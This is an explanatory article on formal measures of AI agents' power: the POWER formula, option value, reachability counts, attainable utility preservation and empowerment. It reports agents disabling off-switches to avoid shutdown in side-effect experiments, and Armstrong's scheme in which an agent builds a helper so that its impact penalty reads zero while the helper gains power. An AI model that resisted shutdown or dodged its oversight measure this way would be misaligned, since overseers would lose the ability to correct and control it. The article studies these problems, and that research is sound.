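# Measuring power and option value in experiments with AI agents

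## What is an agent's power, and how is it defined formally?

In artificial intelligence (AI), instrumental behavior is behavior that gains or keeps means useful for many goals, whatever the agent's own goal is. The usual examples are collecting tools, saving fuel and avoiding shutdown. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to behave this way, an idea now called instrumental convergence. Experimenters have since looked for such behavior in agents they can train and watch. To do so, they try to measure power, which here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

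Suppose a planning agent in a simulated building has to reach a window at the end of a corridor. On the way, it uses a step to pick up a key. A door on its route may be locked. If the door turns out to be open, the key didn't help with the task, but the agent can now enter rooms that were closed to it before, which could be useful if its task changes. The task score doesn't measure this gain, so we need a different number for it.

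Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. A state must include everything that affects what can happen next. In the building, that means where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and which doors are open. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is high for states the designer wants, such as the agent being at the window, and low for the others. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. A reward three steps away is therefore multiplied by 1/8 if γ = 0.5 and by about 0.97 if γ = 0.99. The optimal value of a state, also called its attainable utility, is the highest expected discounted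 reward the agent can obtain from that state under a given reward function.

The formal definition of power comes from a simple setting in which, as in a textbook exercise, the agent is given the whole MDP, including a finite list of states. Many agents have no such list and must learn a world model, usually a neural network, that predicts what will follow from actions. They then plan inside that model. Its states are internal vectors or codes with no labels such as "holds the key", and the space of those vectors is called the latent space.

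### Option value

Economists studied a version of the key problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when the development cannot be undone and information about its consequences will arrive later. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, they showed that preserving the land then has extra value, which strengthens the case for waiting. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

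In a made-up example, developing a piece of land is worth 10 for certain, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal odds. The owner will learn which next year. If the owner has to choose today, development is better, because preservation is worth 8 on average. An owner who waits can develop if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turns out to be worth 16, which gives 13 on average, ignoring the cost of the year's delay. The gain of 3 over developing now comes entirely from choosing after learning the value, so even an owner with no aversion to risk would prefer to wait.

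Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a more abstract account of option value, the worth of keeping choices open while it is uncertain which one will be wanted. Kreps considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. They find a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may find two sets together strictly better than either alone. Kreps proved that these choices can be described as if the person were uncertain about their future tastes. The worth of a set is then the value of its best item according to each possible taste, averaged over those tastes. Replacing tastes with reward functions and items with courses of action gives very nearly the formal definition of power.

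### The POWER formula

That definition is due to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who write it in capitals, POWER, to keep it apart from the everyday word. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions called the reward prior.

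The optimal value of a state under one reward function measures how well the agent could do at one goal. Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions because they follow a view common among philosophers that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money helps with most goals and physical restraint hinders most, so money raises the average and restraint lowers it, even when the agent's own goal is unspecified. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner argued informally that such an average should be informative because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Given two tasks, an agent that dies can do neither, and an agent that gets faster probably improves at both.

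Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. The agent has no control over already being in that state, and luck in where it starts is not part of its ability to shape the future.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes POWER comparable between agents with different horizons. The discount weights for all steps, including the present one, add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without a correction, far-sighted agents would get much higher scores merely because more steps count. POWER excludes the present step, so the remaining weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per future step for an agent that pursues each possible goal optimally.

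If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, as in most of the worked examples and experiments, no state can score below 1/2, because any fixed policy earns 1/2 on average. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, which is n/(n + 1) for n states with uniform rewards. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state with certainty in one step and then stay there.

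### Three states worked through

Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with an environment of eight states, three of which are enough to show how it behaves. In the dead end, which could represent shutdown, the agent must stay forever. In the free state, it can stay or move to a neighboring state, where it can also stay. In the half-loop state, it can likewise stay or move to a neighbor, but from that neighbor it must return on the next step.

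With independent uniform rewards, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor, because the agent collects one state's reward forever and that reward averages 1/2.

In the free state, the agent compares two rewards, goes to the state with the larger one and stays there. The expected maximum of two uniform draws is 2/3, so POWER is 2/3, again for any discount factor.

The half-loop state takes a little more work. Let x be its own reward and y its neighbor's. An agent that stays collects x, x, x and so on; an agent that goes back and forth collects y, x, y, x. In both cases every second step pays x, and the choice concerns only the steps in between, which pay whichever of x and y is larger. Discounting gives the in-between steps a share of 1/(1 + γ) and the others a share of γ/(1 + γ). The expected maximum is 2/3 and the expected value of x is 1/2, so

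POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

At γ = 0.5 this is 0.917/1.5, or about 0.61, between the dead end and the free state. For an agent that looks barely one step ahead, it approaches 2/3, because such an agent gives almost no weight to having to step back later. As γ approaches 1, it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58. The discount factor can therefore change how much better one state is than another. The half-loop state is nearly as good as the free state for a very short-sighted agent, but close to midway between the free state and the dead end for a very far-sighted one.

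### What the score depends on

Changing the reward prior can even reverse the order of the states' POWER scores. If the prior puts all its weight on a single reward function that gives 1 at the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has POWER 1, the highest possible, and the free state has POWER 0. One therefore needs to know the prior to interpret a POWER score. An independent prior draws each state's reward separately, so the score also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

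The free state has more power than the dead end in a sense that Turner and colleagues define by counting reward distributions, which they liken to a vote. They start with any reward distribution and consider every version of it made by reassigning its rewards among the states. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" reward distributions if, whichever distribution one starts with, at least as many versions give it strictly more POWER as give it strictly less.

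The prior that rewards a single state illustrates the comparison. With eight states, it has eight versions, one for each state that could be rewarded. The free state has more POWER than the dead end in two of them, those that reward the free state or its neighbor, and the dead end has more in one. In the other five, neither state can reach the reward, so both have POWER 0. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary use, since the free state meets the definition with more POWER in only two of the eight versions. An equal count also satisfies the definition, as when the same prior gives the free state more POWER than the half-loop state in two versions and less in two others.

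The general theorem compares the POWER of two states by comparing the agent's options from each. An option is a list of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state under a given policy. If the options from one state contain a relabeled copy of the options from another (leaving out those that are never strictly the best for any reward function), the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. The proof considers the versions of a distribution produced by reassigning rewards among states, and pairs each version that gives the second state more POWER with a swapped version that gives the first state more. If a distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform rewards do, reassigning the rewards changes nothing, so there is only one version and the first state must have at least as much POWER under it.

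Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about real agents from such counts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. Thorstad's example is a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A permuted version of that person would rather rob her, but it does not follow that the person could easily have turned out that way, since upbringing and learning do not shuffle values at random. Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers do try to specify good rewards. The objection seems strongest against using POWER to predict what agents will do. A POWER score can still describe what a position would allow, if the experimenter reports the prior and, preferably, tries more than one.

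Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares positions without a prior, using the lotteries each makes available. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it. These results cover survival fairly well, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of this kind can order every pair of positions, so an experimenter who wants a number for every state has to assume a prior.

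### Agents that plan imperfectly

The definition of POWER so far assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. As Turner and colleagues point out, the optimal value of walking into a shop then includes the lottery jackpot, because some policy has you buying the winning ticket. Yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

Their remedy replaces the best policy with the policy the agent would actually follow. A function they call pol returns that policy for each reward function and discount factor, and the score averages the value the agent achieves with it. If pol returns optimal policies, the result is ordinary POWER.

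They test the idea on an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach three of the five terminal states but will almost never find the other two.

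With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor of 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned the way to three terminal states, and to 5/6 with complete knowledge. The two versions of POWER rank left and right differently. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose from three terminal states instead of two (3/4 against 2/3). An agent that has only explored at random has more on the left (2/3 against 1/2), because it can find only one terminal state on the right.

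Most trained agents are in the second position. Their power can also grow because their policies improve, even if their situation in the environment stays the same. An experimenter who compares scores from early and late in training has to separate that growth from anything the agent gained in its environment.

Later work has adopted the idea of scoring what an agent would actually achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures the power of people who live alongside an AI system. For each goal a person might have, it estimates the probability of success under the system's actual policy and a model of how people behave. It then raises each probability to a chosen exponent, combines the results across goals and takes the base-2 logarithm, which gives the person's power in bits.

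### Maps of POWER in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues studied POWER through mathematical proofs. In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed it in gridworlds, simulated grids of square cells where the agent moves one cell at a time or stays put.

To estimate each cell's power, the experimenter draws a reward for every cell, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and then finds the optimal values by value iteration. This starts with a guess for each cell's value and repeatedly replaces it with the cell's reward plus γ times the highest value among the cells within one move, until the values settle. The result is every cell's optimal value for one reward function. The experimenter repeats this with fresh rewards, averages each cell's optimal values, and applies the formula.

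On a grid of three by three cells, the center had more POWER than the corners. As the agent becomes more short-sighted (γ approaches 0), POWER approaches the expected reward of the best cell within one move. A corner has three such cells, including itself, and the center has five, so their POWER approaches 3/4 and 5/6 respectively.

In a maze with γ = 0.01, Harris found high POWER at junctions, less in corridors and least in dead ends, and all the junctions scored about the same wherever they lay. With γ = 0.99, the high scores were in a few cells near the middle of the maze. For example, two junctions offer the agent the same number of moves, but the bottom right corner is at least ten steps from one of them, while every cell in the maze is within seven steps of the other. The two are worth about the same to an agent that hardly values anything beyond the next step. A far-sighted agent does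 better at the central one, because the largest reward is never more than seven steps away. An irregular grid of 220 cells gave the same pattern, with many local peaks at γ = 0.1 and a few central ones at γ = 0.99.

In the far-sighted case, where Harris calls POWER "concentrated", the peaks are real but only slightly higher than the cells around them. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, neighboring cells in the maze can differ by no more than 0.01. Harris's animation of the maze scales its colors from the lowest to the highest score within each frame, so a small spread looks as vivid as a large one. Anyone who repeats the experiment will need to sample enough reward functions to resolve such differences.

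In these grids, absolute POWER rises with the planning horizon because the agent can stay in any cell. Harris says that it always rises, but the half-loop state has less POWER the further ahead the agent looks.

Gladstone AI has released the code as POWERplay, an open-source Python tool. It estimates the POWER of states in an MDP, handles some settings with more than one agent, and can reproduce the figures from Harris's posts. The method visits every state for every sampled reward function, so it is practical for an environment with 220 cells but not for one whose states are camera images.

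### Having power and seeking it

All these scores belong to states, so Turner and colleagues define power-seeking separately, for actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. For the agent in the building, picking up the key seeks more POWER than walking past if the average over goals is higher with the key than without it. The definition compares two actions in one environment and does not address why the agent chose either.

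An action that leads to more POWER is not necessarily optimal for a larger share of reward functions, so agents may not choose it more often. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, heading for the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. Tarsney gives another example, with three outcomes. Going up leads to a lottery that gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with two outcomes swapped, so going down offers an equivalent lottery plus one more. But both lower lotteries beat the upper one exactly when the agent prefers the second outcome to the first, so an agent with random goals goes down only half the time. If utilities are independent and uniform, the extra lottery raises the average attainable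 value by 1/36 but doesn't change the probability of going down.

POWER may also fall while an agent is doing well. Harris suggests that an agent with a single fixed goal would first gather POWER and then give it up, closing off other possibilities as it nears its goal. One could check this by plotting POWER along an agent's path to see whether it rises towards junctions and then drops. Harris expects such an agent to end with zero POWER. Under the uniform prior it would end at 1/2, the score of a dead end, but the curve would have the same shape. If Harris is right, a low final score is not evidence that the agent never sought power.

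*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems about tendencies from optimal agents to many decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. This brings the theory closer to trained systems, but its results are still counts over possible parameters and don't explain why any particular agent acts as it does.

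Those reasons can differ even when the behavior looks the same. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. Thorstad also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they placed it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because it had come to value keys for their own sake. A planner that takes a key in case a door is locked gains the same POWER from it, but only the planner's behavior is instrumental.

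## What do reachable-state counts and attainable-utility measures capture?

Like POWER, reachable-state counts and attainable-utility measures average optimal value over a set of goals. The three differ mainly in which goals they include. A reachable-state count has a separate goal of reaching each state. An attainable-utility measure uses a finite list of reward functions supplied by the experimenter, called the auxiliary reward set.

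Most of the work on reachable-state counts and attainable-utility measures comes from research on side effects, the unnecessary damage an agent does while carrying out its task, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path. Researchers wanted to penalize agents for changing what remains possible afterwards. Experimenters can use the same quantities to score power, but some choices that work well in a penalty are poorly suited to this purpose.

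### Counting reachable states

The simplest score is the number of states the agent can reach from its current state, either within a fixed number of steps or with no limit. Take a row of five cells in which the agent can stay put or move one cell at a time. With no step limit, it can reach all five cells from any cell, so every cell scores 5. With a limit of one step, the middle cell scores 3 and an end cell scores 2.

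Without a step limit, the count of reachable states can never rise as the agent moves through a deterministic world, where every action has only one possible result. Any state the agent can reach after an action was already reachable before it, by taking that action first. When the agent in the building picks up the key, the rooms behind the locked door add nothing to the count, because the agent could already reach them by fetching the key. An unlimited count can therefore show whether an agent kept or lost options, but showing a gain over time requires a step limit or a discount.

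Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind use a discount. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as the optimal value at x of a reward of 1 for first reaching y and 0 otherwise:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γ^N ]

Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in three steps has a reachability of 0.729, the current state has 1, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. In the row of five cells, the average reachability over all cells is 0.88 from the middle and 0.82 from an end. Picking up the key can now raise the average, because the agent then needs fewer steps to reach the locked rooms.

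If outcomes are uncertain, the expectation reflects both the delay in reaching y and the chance of never reaching it. With γ = 1, delay no longer matters, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Adding up these probabilities is stricter than counting every state the agent has some chance of reaching. If the agent gets one try at a door that opens one time in a hundred, the room behind it adds 0.01 to the total instead of 1.

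### When the count equals POWER

The plain count of reachable states matches POWER exactly if the world is deterministic, the agent can stay in any state, and rewards follow one particular prior. This prior picks one of the n states uniformly at random and gives it a reward of 1, while all the others get 0.

If the rewarded state is d steps away, the best policy goes there and stays. It collects 1 at step d and at every later step, which is worth γ^d/(1 − γ). The current state pays nothing, so there is nothing to subtract, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ as the POWER formula requires leaves γ^(d−1). If the rewarded state is the current one, the agent stays where it is, and its reward after the present step is worth γ/(1 − γ), which rescales to 1. A rewarded state that the agent cannot reach contributes 0. Averaging over the n equally likely cases gives

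POWER(s, γ) = (1/n) × [ 1 + the sum of γ^(d−1) over the other reachable states ]

As γ approaches 1, every term in the sum approaches 1, so the bracket approaches the number of reachable states, including the current one, and POWER approaches the share of all states that the agent can reach. For smaller γ, POWER is the average discounted reachability with each distance shortened by one step, because it starts counting at the next step. In the row of five cells with γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.96 in the middle and 0.89 at either end.

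Counting reachable states overstates POWER when the agent can reach a state but cannot stay there. From the half-loop state, the agent can reach two of the eight states, but it cannot stay at the neighbor. If the neighbor carries the reward, the agent collects it only every second step, so POWER approaches 1.5/8 rather than 2/8.

The usual prior assumes independent uniform rewards. Under this prior, a very far-sighted agent that can reach k states and stay in any of them goes to the best one, whose expected reward is k/(k + 1). This ranks states in the same order as the count does, but each additional state adds less. Going from one reachable state to two raises POWER by 1/6, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by about 0.0001. Reporting a raw count assumes that each additional state is worth as much as the one before.

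### The Box environment and relative reachability

A penalty for side effects has to compare the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. An obvious comparison is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability and define it as 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) is the reachability of the baseline b from the current state s. This measure uses a single goal, reaching b.

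The Box environment shows a problem with penalizing unreachability. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the original state is not exactly restored. Both moves make the baseline unreachable and get the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to take the longer route. Similarly, unreachability gives one broken vase the same score as a hundred.

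Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, uses every state as a goal:

RR(s; b) = (1/n) × the sum over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Relative reachability takes the reachability each state loses relative to the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results. Suppose the agent could still reach all 100 states if it did nothing, but pushing the box right puts 20 of them out of reach and pushing it down puts 70 out of reach. Without a discount, relative reachability is 0.2 for the first move and 0.7 for the second. The undiscounted measure counts only irreversible changes, while the discounted one also counts delays in reaching a state.

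Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for every action in every state. The agents got 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the best, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the agent took the safe route, and 0 meant it left the box in the corner. Unreachability scored 0 with each of the three baselines, the same as no penalty at all. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with all three. Unreachability gives both routes the same penalty, so no weight could make the agent prefer the safe one.

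Unreachability passed one test that relative reachability and attainable utility failed. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry human, and the starting state soon becomes unreachable whatever the agent does. When the starting state was the baseline, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to keep states that contain the dish reachable. The unreachability penalty was always at its maximum, so it had no influence on the agent's behavior and gave the agent no reason to interfere.

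Relative reachability also differs from the change in the number of reachable states, because gains elsewhere cannot cancel losses. If an agent destroys the sushi and leaves a vase in its place, it may be able to reach as many states as before. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about empowerment, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of a count of reachable states. Relative reachability would still record the lost sushi states in full. It therefore measures damage to existing options, and an agent scores 0 if it doubles its options without losing any.

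A score for power would include the gains. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues come close to this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They suppose that after the current task the agent will get a second one, which is to reach a state drawn uniformly at random. The average optimal value over these tasks is the average discounted reachability, which their algorithm estimates by sampling tasks instead of going through every state. If the only possible second task is to return to the start, the average reduces to a reward for reversibility.

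When the agent is rewarded with this average, it has an incentive to stop a human from eating food that some future task might need. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by giving credit for each task only up to what the baseline would have allowed, which also removes the agent's reward for gaining power. In a deterministic world, the capped reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

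### Attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to reach a state in one step, but only by accepting a large negative reward. Discounted reachability accounts for the time this takes but not for the negative reward. An attainable-utility measure can account for the negative reward because it can use any reward function as a goal.

It compares action values. The action value Q_i(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward under reward function R_i for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Write ∅ for doing nothing. With N auxiliary rewards, the attainable-utility change of an action is

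AU change(s, a) = (1/N) × the sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turns these differences into a penalty, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The method divides the sum of the differences by the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In a power score it would be a drawback, because the divisor grows with the agent's abilities, so the same gain would count for less the stronger the agent's position.

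Krakovna and colleagues (2018) write relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; b) = the sum over x of w_x × f( V_x(b) − V_x(s) )

Here x runs over the goals, V_x is the optimal value for goal x, w_x is a weight and f determines how differences count. Relative reachability has one goal per state and an f that keeps only losses, while attainable utility uses the auxiliary rewards as goals and an f that takes the absolute value. A measure can also mix these choices, for instance by counting only losses over an auxiliary reward set. Plain unreachability nearly fits too. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of such measures, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that it resembles attainable utility with a single reward that changes whenever the baseline does.

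### The first gridworld tests

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The task reward did not penalize any of these side effects.

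The auxiliary rewards didn't include them either. By default there were 30, and each gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned its action values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Most of the tested versions then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A pass in the table means the version achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
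|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The version of relative reachability in the test counted only losses, which explains why it failed with the off-switch, and used a different baseline from AUP, which explains why it failed with the vase. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's choices on both points. The results therefore don't show that random rewards are better goals than states.

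More surprisingly, the method worked with only five random reward functions. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, we would expect it to need an enormous number before one happened to discourage a given side effect. This result supports the idea that optimal values for different goals rise and fall together, at least in grids this small. Turner's 2022 thesis also reports option-preserving behavior in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

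AUP without planning fails the off-switch test because it measures only a small difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and an action value assumes optimal behavior from the next step on, so an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch one step later. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 in such a case, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The planning versions avoid this problem by assuming that the agent keeps doing nothing for several steps before they compare the values. Experimenters face the same problem when they score an agent for taking a tool. If the tool will still be there at the next step, taking it now changes attainable utility very little.

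### Gains, losses and net change

AUP is meant to prevent damage, but it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner first proposed the method, gives an example of each that he counts as a large impact. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips uses up resources that other goals would need, so most attainable utilities fall. An agent that invents a powerful, widely applicable optimization algorithm becomes better at almost everything, so most attainable utilities rise.

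The practical reason to penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses is that an agent penalized only for losses is free to avoid being shut down. A shut-down agent can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. When Krakovna and colleagues used inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses left it alone. They add that penalizing both also discourages the agent from making desirable changes.

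Averaging absolute changes in attainable utility is a mistake when scoring power, because losses raise the score as much as gains do. Suppose the agent in the building can carry only one object and swaps its flashlight for the key. It can now enter the locked rooms but can't work in the dark cellar. If its attainable utility rises by 0.3 for one auxiliary reward, falls by 0.3 for another and stays the same for a third, the absolute changes average 0.2 but the signed changes average 0. The swap had a sizable effect on what the agent can do but gave it no more power on balance. Destroying the flashlight without taking the key would only make the agent weaker, but the absolute measure would still be positive. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent gained power should therefore average the signed difference Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅), and perhaps report gains and losses separately.

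### When auxiliary rewards estimate POWER

With the sign kept, a random auxiliary reward set gives a sampling estimate of a difference in POWER. Suppose the experimenter draws the rewards independently from a prior under which every state has the same expected reward. Both action values include the reward for the current state, which cancels, and what remains is γ times the difference between the optimal values of the next states. Reversing the two corrections in Turner and colleagues' formula for POWER then shows that, as the number of rewards grows, the average signed change approaches

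(γ² / (1 − γ)) × (expected POWER after acting − expected POWER after doing nothing)

Multiplying the average by (1 − γ)/γ² therefore estimates how much more POWER the action leads to than doing nothing. Harris's maps of POWER use the same kind of sampling for states instead of actions.

The error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of reward functions, so going from 30 to 3,000 makes it ten times smaller. Using the same reward functions for both actions also makes the comparison more precise, because a reward function that gives unusually high values raises both estimates, and the excess cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The five reward functions that were enough to steer an agent around a crate may be far too few to rank two neighboring cells in Harris's maze, where the difference at γ = 0.99 is at most 0.01.

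AUP and POWER treat the end of an episode differently. In the AUP gridworlds, every auxiliary value drops to 0 once the agent reaches its goal, because the episode is over and the agent can collect no more reward. As a result, an agent with a λ above 1 never finishes its task. In the POWER formula, the agent stays in the final state and keeps receiving its reward, so that state's POWER is still 1/2 under the uniform prior. A signed measure with AUP's convention would therefore show a much steeper fall in power at the end of a task than POWER does.

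A hand-picked set of goals does not estimate POWER under a broad prior, however many goals it contains. Suppose designers follow Turner and colleagues' suggestion for more realistic settings: they first train an agent to handle vases, clean up and make widgets, then use those three goals as the auxiliary set for a new task. The resulting penalty responds to broken vases, messes and interference with the equipment. As a power score, it applies only to an agent whose possible goals are those three. Access to a bank account would not raise the score unless it helped with one of them, and sampling more carefully from the set would not reveal the omission. The rewards for the next states may also fail to cancel, in which case the score mixes power with an immediate payoff. Experimenters can still choose goals by hand to focus on a particular kind of ability, but they should report the list as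 part of the result.

Computation limits the size of both the set of states and the set of auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three limitations of AUP: it requires optimal action values for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. Only the first is a problem for someone who only records the score. Exact relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, since it compares all pairs of states.

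### Which states and goals should count?

A reachable-state count gives every state the same weight, and the result depends on what the designer included in the description of a state. If the building has a panel of ten light switches, access to the panel multiplies the number of reachable states by 1,024, while a key to the front door may add only a few dozen. Picking up the key can even lower the count, because an agent that cannot put it down can no longer reach any state in which the key lies on the floor.

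Krakovna and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and propose weighting each state, perhaps using human feedback to learn the weights. In terms of POWER, these weights are a reward prior because they set how likely each state is to be the one that carries the reward. Weighting answers the objection about light switches, but the experimenter then has to defend the weights, just as anyone who computes POWER has to defend a prior. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that any measure of change requires some judgment about which features matter to people. A sensible check is to repeat the count without the trivial features and see whether the ranking of the agent's actions stays the same.

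Small auxiliary sets raise the opposite worry, that they will leave out whole kinds of power. AUP's success with five rewards only partly answers this, because each of those rewards assigned a number to every state in a small grid, so anything the agent did was likely to affect some of them. Five hand-written goals usually assign the same value to most of the world, and an agent's power over that part can grow without changing the score. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defend the use of single-state goals by arguing that complex tasks often break down into simple ones. An agent that preserves its ability to use each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The argument is weaker when the parts compete, as when the agent has enough fuel to reach either of two rooms but not both in turn.

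### Power held by a helper

All these measures describe what the agent itself could do. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how an agent can exploit this by building a second agent. Suppose an AUP agent builds a helper. Whenever the agent pursues an auxiliary reward, the helper assists or hinders it just enough to keep its attainable utility where it would have been without the helper. At all other times, the helper works on the agent's real task without restriction. The agent then does nothing, and because its penalty is measured against doing nothing, the penalty is always zero, however much power the helper acquires.

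The trick works only if the agent gives up some control. If it could order the helper to pursue an auxiliary reward, those orders would be among its possible actions, and the helper's abilities would raise its attainable utility. Armstrong notes that an agent can achieve a similar effect without a helper by restricting its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn towards something it walks past that would earn it an auxiliary reward.

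Measures that penalize losses work better. A helper that the agent doesn't control cannot replace an ability the agent has lost, so relative reachability still gives the agent a reason to preserve its own options. But Naiff and Goel add that an agent that gains enough power this way could do a lot of damage and still be able to reach most states.

One reply is to measure changes in the world, such as changes in air pressure or stock prices, whoever causes them, instead of the agent's abilities. This may work as a penalty, but it doesn't measure power, because an agent can have an ability and never use it. Another reply is to score the agent and its helpers as one agent. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a helper in general, because a boulder that the agent has set rolling towards its goal may serve the same purpose as a programmed robot.

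The problem is easier to handle when experimenters record a score without training the agent on it, because the agent then gains nothing by keeping the score low. It hardly arises in a gridworld with a single moving agent and nothing to build, but it does arise for software agents that can start copies of themselves or delegate work to other programs. In those cases, the experimenter at least knows which programs the agent started, and can compute the score both for the agent alone and for the whole group.

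## How closely does empowerment track power?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choices can influence its own future. Unlike POWER, reachable-state counts and attainable-utility measures, it doesn't need a set of goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single utility function that would treat money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium in the same way.

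### Information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If outcome s has probability p(s), the entropy of the outcome is

H(S) = − the sum over s of p(s) × log2 p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information between an action A and an outcome S is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

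I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

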